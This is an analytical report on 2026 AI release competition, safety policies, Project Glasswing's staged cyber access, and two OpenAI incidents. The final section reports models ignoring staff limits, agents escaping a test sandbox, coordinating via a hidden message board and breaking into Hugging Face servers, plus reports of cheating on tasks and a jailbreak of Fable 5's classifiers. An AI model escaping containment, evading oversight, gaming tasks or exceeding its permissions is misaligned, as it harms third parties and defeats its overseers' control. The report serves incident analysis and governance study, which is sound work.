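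A company can document models this quickly partly because it does not start from scratch each time. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a new release only if it could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that an existing safeguards report does not already address, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. But GPT-5.2 was a fairly large step. It matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. Skill at office work does not prove that a model can build weapons, but a jump of that size is a reason to repeat the slower tests.

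### Other reasons for a cluster

Four releases in 25 days could be a coincidence rather than a race. Segreto counted 24 flagship releases by seven companies in 2025, or about 1.6 in an average 25-day period. If the companies had picked their dates at random, the chance of four or more releases in any given 25-day period would have been about one in twelve. A year has more than 14 separate 25-day periods, so the chance that at least one would contain four or more releases was about 70%.

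The time of year probably mattered too. At least two companies released major models in the last two months of 2023, 2024 and 2026. A company that wants a model in use before the holidays has to release it by about mid-December. But OpenAI and Anthropic also released models on the same day in February and September 2026, so year-end planning cannot explain every cluster.

Chip supply could bring releases closer together if several companies received new hardware, and so finished training, at about the same time. But Google trains Gemini on chips it designs itself, so a shipment from a common supplier would not explain Gemini's release date. OpenAI was clearly short of computing power, since Altman had to take it from other projects, but a shortage like that affects which quarter a model is ready in more than which week it comes out.

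A company can't release a model before training it. Google and OpenAI both credited improvements in pre-training, which takes months, so neither could have built its model in response to the other's. Once a model is trained, though, rivalry can lead a company to release it sooner than it otherwise would. The reports of a changed release date concern only GPT-5.2. Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also came out close together, but this is weak evidence of a race, because chance and the time of year could also explain it.

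### Why waiting alone is expensive

An invented example shows how competition can lead companies to test less than they would all prefer. Companies A and B have equally good models ready. Each can release now or test for another month, and neither knows what the other will do. Their customers are worth 20 points in total. If both release at the same time, each gets 10. If one releases a month earlier, it takes customers worth 4 points from the other. Releasing without the extra tests costs a company an average of 2 points in repairs, refunds and lawsuits.

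| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests longer | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 12 |
| A releases now | A gets 12, B gets 6 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

If B tests longer, A gets 12 by releasing and 10 by testing longer. If B releases, A gets 8 by releasing and 6 by testing longer. A does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both release and get 8, though each would get 10 if both tested longer. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

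The result depends on customers switching quickly and companies losing little from mistakes. Releasing early benefits a company only when the customers it wins or keeps are worth more than it loses from the faults it lets through. Here, the customers are worth 4 points and the faults lose it 2. If courts raised the loss from a faulty release to 5 points, both companies would do better to wait. Families' lawsuits against OpenAI increase that loss, but usually long after the release. Waiting would also be the better choice if the extra month improved the model by an amount worth more than 2 points, and the OpenAI employees who asked for more time may have been betting on that.

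Harm to others does not change the decision, because it does not lower the payoff of the company that causes it. Suppose each early release also takes 3 points from the other company, perhaps because a scandal damages trust in all AI products. If both release early, each now gets 5 instead of 8. Releasing early is still better for each company, since waiting while the other releases would bring only 3.

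Companies also face this choice repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible. Suppose A and B both wait, and each will stop waiting for good if the other releases early. A company that releases early gains 2 points in that round but loses 2 in every later round, so it should keep waiting if it values the next round at least half as much as the current one. This works only if each company can tell how long the other tested, and outsiders usually can't. Cooperation is harder with more companies, because any one of the four that released models in these weeks could have ended the arrangement.

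### The clause in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI had addressed a related problem seven months before the code red, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, under the conditions described above, if a rival develops or releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the rival's model would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only in the area of capability concerned, and it must share information to support its claim that it remains more protective than the rival.

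Suppose 100 people want help with an attack and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of them. If all 95 then get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, the safeguards have prevented nothing, and relaxing them to stop only 50 would do no extra harm. But if one in five of the people OpenAI refuses gives up, the strict safeguards prevent 19 attempts and the relaxed ones only 10. OpenAI would still meet its condition of staying more protective than the rival while letting nine more people through. The condition that protects the public is therefore that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. To check this, with the rival already selling its model, OpenAI would have to find out how many people give up.

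The clause requires OpenAI to stay above its rival's level of protection, so a rival with no safeguards would leave OpenAI a great deal of room to lower its own. Critics objected to the clause as soon as OpenAI published it, and coverage in Fortune (2025) included a statement from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it explained GPT-5.2's timing, and the clause concerns safeguards, not release dates.

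### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, and to pause training or delay release if it couldn't do so in time. On February 24, 2026, 75 days after GPT-5.2 came out, Anthropic published version 3.0 without the promise to pause or delay. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Earlier versions had presented some of these industry recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

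Anthropic's main reason resembles the payoff example. It wrote that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

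Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that "more powerful models are available by the time they're completed."

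Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements for stronger models on its own. It cited the research organization RAND, which considers the security needed to stop the most capable attackers from stealing a model "currently not possible". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, adds another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision. If admitting that a model is dangerous forces a company to stop, the company has an incentive not to admit it.

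Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, all of which depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until it at least matches their protection |
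| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, which a model would meet if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In terms of the payoff example, Anthropic will wait when it has no rival to lose customers to, or when its rivals are also careful. It does not promise to wait in a close race against a careless competitor. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

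Critics and defenders disagreed more about what the old policy had promised than about the new one. By its second version, the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act. Karnofsky and other defenders of the revision therefore think the promise was always conditional. The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the exception applied only when another developer had moved first and Anthropic's added risk was small, whereas Anthropic was now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

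Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for breaking its word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said he had never believed the promise. Thezvi welcomed Anthropic's honesty in changing the policy before it had to break it, but worried that other companies' behavior would become an excuse for almost any release, and that other developers would become less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how policy and cooperation would develop, and that its new commitments still had "some heft".

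Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first criticized Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but came to cautiously favor it. They thought the decision made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise it would not keep or an exception it would have to invoke. They suggested promises that would be easy to keep and would not depend on rivals, such as requiring board approval for any release above a certain level of capability. They also argued that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

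The old promise never led to a pause, but Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build stronger filters against chemical and biological misuse. It switched these on in May 2025 and promises to keep or improve them. In place of the promise to pause, it now publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as risky.

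Anthropic's Risk Reports don't follow its release schedule. At the company's recent average of 66 days between its largest public models, one report would cover one to three of them, though the company promises a separate discussion whenever a new model is significantly more capable. It had relaxed an earlier deadline in October 2024, requiring a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements instead of three, because the shorter schedule had made teams prioritize frequent evaluations.

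Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the 134 days to July 8, 2026. The table of contents in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists the appendix on competitors.

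## Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6: limited access before general release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, although six weeks earlier it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it wanted these organizations to repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. It released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public 63 days later. The US government then forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies first.

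| Model | Dates in 2026 | Days | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 to June 9 | 63 | About 50 organizations, and about 150 more invited on June 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1 | 19 | No customers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 12 to June 26 | 14 | No customers; some US organizations then regained access |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9 | 13 | About 20 companies that the US government had approved |

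### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by the announcement, so their head start was longer than 63 days.

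Early on, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

Anthropic published its first results on May 22, day 45, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of these flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

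It was more exact about open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 such projects.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software | Number by May 22 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
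| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to have a fix | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the reported flaws to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request, so not all the reported flaws are among the confirmed ones. Anthropic had yet to report another 827.

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a fix. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, but acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, which was already generally available.

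Anthropic began limited access by helping defenders find flaws. Within 45 days it had learned that checking and fixing the flaws took longer than finding them, and in June it said it would shift its support toward reporting flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

A head start is worth more when the limited-access model can do things that public models can't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the evidence on the model's ability to find flaws separately from the evidence on its ability to write exploits, which are code or input that takes advantage of a flaw.

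Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one score. On this score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public 16 days after Glasswing began, was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal based on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both scored close to the maximum. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed each time.

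Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one notable organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The security startup AISLE said that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a data-transfer program that had already been heavily audited and scanned with AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity, which save experts' time.

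Part of Glasswing's benefit therefore came from money and organization, which Anthropic could have provided even if the model had been public. Exclusive access mattered more for exploits, because a model that reliably turns known flaws into working attacks leaves everyone less time to install fixes.

### What changed before Fable 5

In April Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, because that model would be less dangerous than Mythos Preview if the safeguards failed. It released Opus 4.7 nine days later and Opus 4.8 on May 28. Iterative deployment was supposed to work this way, with safeguards tested on a weaker model first. Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards as an extension of its earlier ones.

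The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model through distillation, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models, including from business customers, for 30 days to help it catch attacks spread over many requests.

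Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. This "safety margin" was much wider than for any earlier model. A wide margin can partly make up for having less time to refine the classifiers, because engineers who can't yet tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones can block nearly all of them. Anthropic did roughly this, which let it release the model sooner, but biologists got answers from a weaker model.

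Outsiders tried to break the safeguards before launch. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting faults, found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. AISI made progress toward one in a brief first attempt, so the bounty result was good but not conclusive.

On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, repeated that the company had yet to develop them. Fable 5 came out seven days later. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, so the work must have been close to finished on June 2, but the public could not see what had convinced the company that week that the safeguards were strong enough.

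The June 2 expansion covered organizations in more than 15 countries and brought in industries such as power, water and health care, which had few places in the first group. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so none could have had Mythos Preview for more than seven days before Fable 5 appeared. Their head start continued after that release because the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from doing the work that made Mythos dangerous.

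Staged access to hacking skills became a permanent division between customers, because Anthropic never made those skills generally available. It reserved them for Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, and released Mythos 5 first to Glasswing partners. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On October 6, it opened a program with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

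### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order under export control rules that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department had sent it.

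Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic did support giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

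Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained the cause. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite safeguards meant to prevent this. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the researchers' report for about two weeks. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

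Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 of them according to *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

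If this account is right, customers lost access to the model for 19 days while Anthropic fixed a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new. But most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor. The government also had reason to be cautious, because it could not know on June 12 whether someone would develop the technique into something more harmful.

The most useful lesson concerned how to judge such findings. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a common scale with four criteria:

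- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can discover or obtain it

Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. If there had been an agreed scale, officials could have asked for those tests before ordering a shutdown. The companies drafting the scale would be scoring their own models, so a government or an independent body would have to check how they do it.

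### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, after showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need government approval for each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, referring to trusted partners whose participation it had "shared with the government".

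OpenAI wanted to use the preview to see whether its safeguards constrained misuse and still let legitimate users do their work, and it planned to use those users' feedback to remove unnecessary blocks. Unlike Glasswing, the preview was not a campaign to repair software. Its 13 days would have been too short for one, since fixing a single serious open-source flaw took two weeks on average.

CAISI did the government's testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director were involved.

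OpenAI's findings about GPT-5.6's capabilities changed little between the preview and the general release. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) rated all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not "Critical" for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the code Google's Chrome browser is built on, Sol found bugs and parts of exploits but no complete working attack. OpenAI kept the same ratings in the card it published for the general release on July 9, though the preview may still have improved the safeguards.

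The preview did give outsiders time to read about other behavior. The preview card reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked more often than GPT-5.5 did, although rarely. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had previously tested under the same conditions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Cybersecurity concerns, rather than these findings, had reportedly prompted the restriction, and the findings did not stop the general release. In July GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in an incident inside OpenAI.

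Accounts conflicted over whether the government was approving releases. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release (*Axios' Scoop (2026)*). Yet Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had written of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The Fable 5 order shows why a company might treat a voluntary request as binding, since OpenAI received its request within two weeks of seeing a competitor lose its best model overnight.

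### How long a head start lasts

In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. But on June 26, 80 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a benchmark of real flaws in a browser component, while producing about a third as much text. One benchmark doesn't show that the two models were equal, but Anthropic could not have kept a general lead for long by withholding its model.

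GPT-5.6 came with safeguards, so the harder deadline for defenders is the release of an open-weight model of similar skill. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can run it and remove its refusals, and nobody can shut it down. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

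Four months may be too short an estimate of how long open-weight developers would take to match an unusually large jump. Developers who are four months behind ordinary progress would need longer to match a model that was seven months ahead of the trend, and the possible dates for doing so differ widely.

| Assumption | Open-weight model matches Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models are four months behind Mythos Preview itself | Early August 2026 |
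| GPT-5.6 Sol equals Mythos Preview, and open-weight models are four months behind Sol | Late October 2026 |
| Closed models need seven months to catch up at the usual pace, and open-weight models need four more | Early March 2027 |

Given Epoch AI's uncertainty about the size of the jump, the last date could fall anywhere from November 2026 to September 2027. All three estimates also assume that the general lag applies to hacking, which the index doesn't measure separately. A developer could close the gap faster by training specifically for security work. The Center for AI Safety reported that by early July the Chinese security company 360 had already announced a tool that it said matched Mythos.

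By December 2026 the first two dates had passed. A defender could still hope for the third, but could no longer plan on it.

### Time to repair software

A fix protects people only after they install it. Anthropic says it often takes a long time to fix a flaw after its discovery and for the fix to be widely installed, but it does not measure how long installation takes. To give users time to update, researchers normally publish a flaw 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, whichever comes first. These periods give a rough idea of how long people expect to need.

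If maintainers take the average two weeks to write a fix and users take the customary 45 days to install it, a flaw is repaired 59 days after its maintainers hear of it. A flaw that Anthropic reported on April 7 would be repaired by June 5, four days before Fable 5 came out. If an unprotected model arrived on August 7, only flaws reported by June 9 would be repaired in time. If it arrived in early March 2027, the deadline for reports would be early January.

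The shorter schedule was tight. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws and had confirmed another 827 that it hadn't yet reported. Even if it had sent all 530 reports in the 45 days since April 7, which is generous because it began scanning earlier, the other 827 would have taken 70 more days at that pace. Maintainers would have received the last report on July 31, and users would have installed the fix around September 28. That would be too late if an attacker had an open-weight model in August, but in time if the attacker got one in late October. This estimate also assumes that overloaded maintainers don't slow down and that Mythos Preview finds nothing more, when another 4,450 suspected flaws were still unchecked.

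Organizations that take more than 45 days to install updates would remain exposed for longer. A published fix can also help attackers, who can study what changed to find the flaw and then write an exploit, the step at which Mythos-class models improved most. Anthropic therefore advises companies to install fixes faster and to use protections that don't depend on them, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

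### Objections to limited access

Limited access favors the organizations that receive it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, described Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Several of the partners sell AI or security products, and all of them could protect themselves months before a small competitor. Anthropic replies that these companies' software is so widely used that repairing it protects people who never had the model. It estimated that for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That justifies starting with them, but Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of those.

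It is also hard to tell why some organizations were chosen and others were not. Anthropic described the kinds of organizations it wanted and required them to meet security standards, but it made the selection itself. The government approved GPT-5.6's first customers before it had settled on a regular procedure. A presidential order of June 2 gave the administration until August to set up a classified process for judging models' cyber capabilities. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of what worries the testers could guide attackers, but the government could still publish rules on who may apply, how long a review can last and how a company can appeal. Anthropic's October program is an improvement on invitations because it lets security teams apply for a suitable level of access.

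OpenAI objected that government control of access "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders", and wrote that this should not become the normal way to release a model. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, which would mean that each day of delay hurt defenders more than attackers. If so, there is a case for giving defenders more access during a preview. Glasswing did this for about 50 organizations at the start, and the GPT-5.6 preview began with about 20.

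A delay is worthwhile if testers use it to find something and the developer then acts on it. Glasswing easily meets this standard, since it uncovered thousands of flaws and led to a new understanding of what slowed repairs. The Fable 5 suspension produced one classifier and a draft scale for jailbreaks. There is less public evidence of learning from the GPT-5.6 delay, but it lasted only 13 days.

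Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a further weakness in government testing. AISI had not been able to verify how well the final safeguards worked on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model, and OpenAI had no obligation to follow AISI's advice. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its models and their safeguards, and to assign engineers to help them. That would let testers examine the system customers will use, provided Anthropic finishes the safeguards early enough, since Fable 5's were ready no earlier than the week before its launch.

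## Two incidents inside OpenAI, May to August 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, models misbehaved seriously in two incidents inside OpenAI. In the first, a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for long periods ignored limits that staff had set. In the second, AI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both times the models got past OpenAI's controls by exploiting software weaknesses, and in the second they also used login credentials that people had left exposed online.

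OpenAI published its account of the first incident on July 20 and disclosed the second on July 21. The record of the second shows in more detail how long a company can take to notice, stop and explain a failure. Staff first saw warning signs in late May, 92 days before the full reports came out.

### The model built for long tasks

About two months before the July 20 post, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. A limited group inside the company used the model while OpenAI monitored it. One failure came during the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which require a submission on the public code-sharing site GitHub.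 It spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked it, whereas earlier models had given up at that point.

OpenAI paused access and restored it only after retraining the model and replaying some of the earlier situations with new safeguards. It also added a monitor that can halt a session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model may continue.

OpenAI credits limited, monitored access for this outcome. It says the episode shows iterative deployment working, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. The speedrun failure supports this. Testers who had only seen models stop at an obstacle had little reason to write a test for one that would keep trying for an hour.

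Outsiders can confirm part of the story. The model's submission, number 287, is public, and six later record-setting entries cite it, one of them by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the idea and used it. The idea was a useful training technique and did no harm, but the incident shows that "internal" use can have effects outside a company that the company can't reverse.

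The dates are harder to establish. Anyone can date that one failure from GitHub, which shows when the submission was opened, but OpenAI did not say when it paused access or for how long. It said only that it had begun restoring access "several weeks" before the post. If that means at least three weeks, the model was back in use by June 29, and the public learned of the problem at least 21 days after OpenAI considered it solved.

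Outsiders can't check how well the fixes work. OpenAI wrote that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions in the replays and that the ones they missed were of low severity, but it did not give the number of replays, the share caught or the rate of false alarms. It acknowledged that a model may not repeat the same misbehavior in a replay, so some of the improvement could be luck. Its idea of low severity is also open to question, since one of the missed actions was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command failed because it timed out.

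The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had deliberately left the new safeguards off during the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs it without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers, because refusals would hide how skilled a model is. The agents are supposed to work separately in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with no open internet access.

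Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about to go on general sale, also took part, without the safeguards in customers' versions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

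The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| 2026 | Event | Days since May 26 |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents on an internal software service | |
| May 26 | Agents use the service to reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices messages and unauthorized internet access | 0 |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; staff let the test continue | 32 |
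| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the service fails | 40 |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume | 42 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | 43 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | 51 |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI | 54 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 55 |
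| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | 56 |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports | 92 |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to realize that its agents were responsible.

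Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI contacted the company on July 17 only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on July 19 was about agents that had begun attacking OpenAI's own research network, and the investigation of that attack turned up Hugging Face credentials. The two companies would probably have made the connection eventually, because Hugging Face's investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

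### The signals OpenAI missed

An internal OpenAI team saw the agents' messages in late May, long before the break-in. After the alert on June 27, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were messaging each other and moving through the network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service they were using. Even then, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board.

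OpenAI's public account changed as it learned this. On August 10, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff had not noticed the behavior for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* corrected this on the day of the technical report, reporting that some people had noticed. The main problem was that they did not get the information to those who could have acted on it.

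In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, used "should" instead of "could". If on-call staff had stopped the test on June 27, they would have had two weeks before the break-in to find out why agents were talking to each other.

OpenAI responded quickly on July 5, but it carried out the fourth step of the learning cycle, the fix, without finishing the third, the analysis. In about two days, it removed the exposed credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. It also reported the flaw to the software's developer. It then restarted the tests without knowing why the agents had tried to get out, and within a day agents had found another route.

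The delay may also have made the agents more dangerous. OpenAI had been training the research model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Its later review found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. In an ordinary release cycle, a fault discovered late is repeated in the next model, but here the unnoticed fault was part of the conditions in which the next model was trained.

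OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors, which read the reasoning that models write as they work, already covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. The estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using what it knew about this incident.

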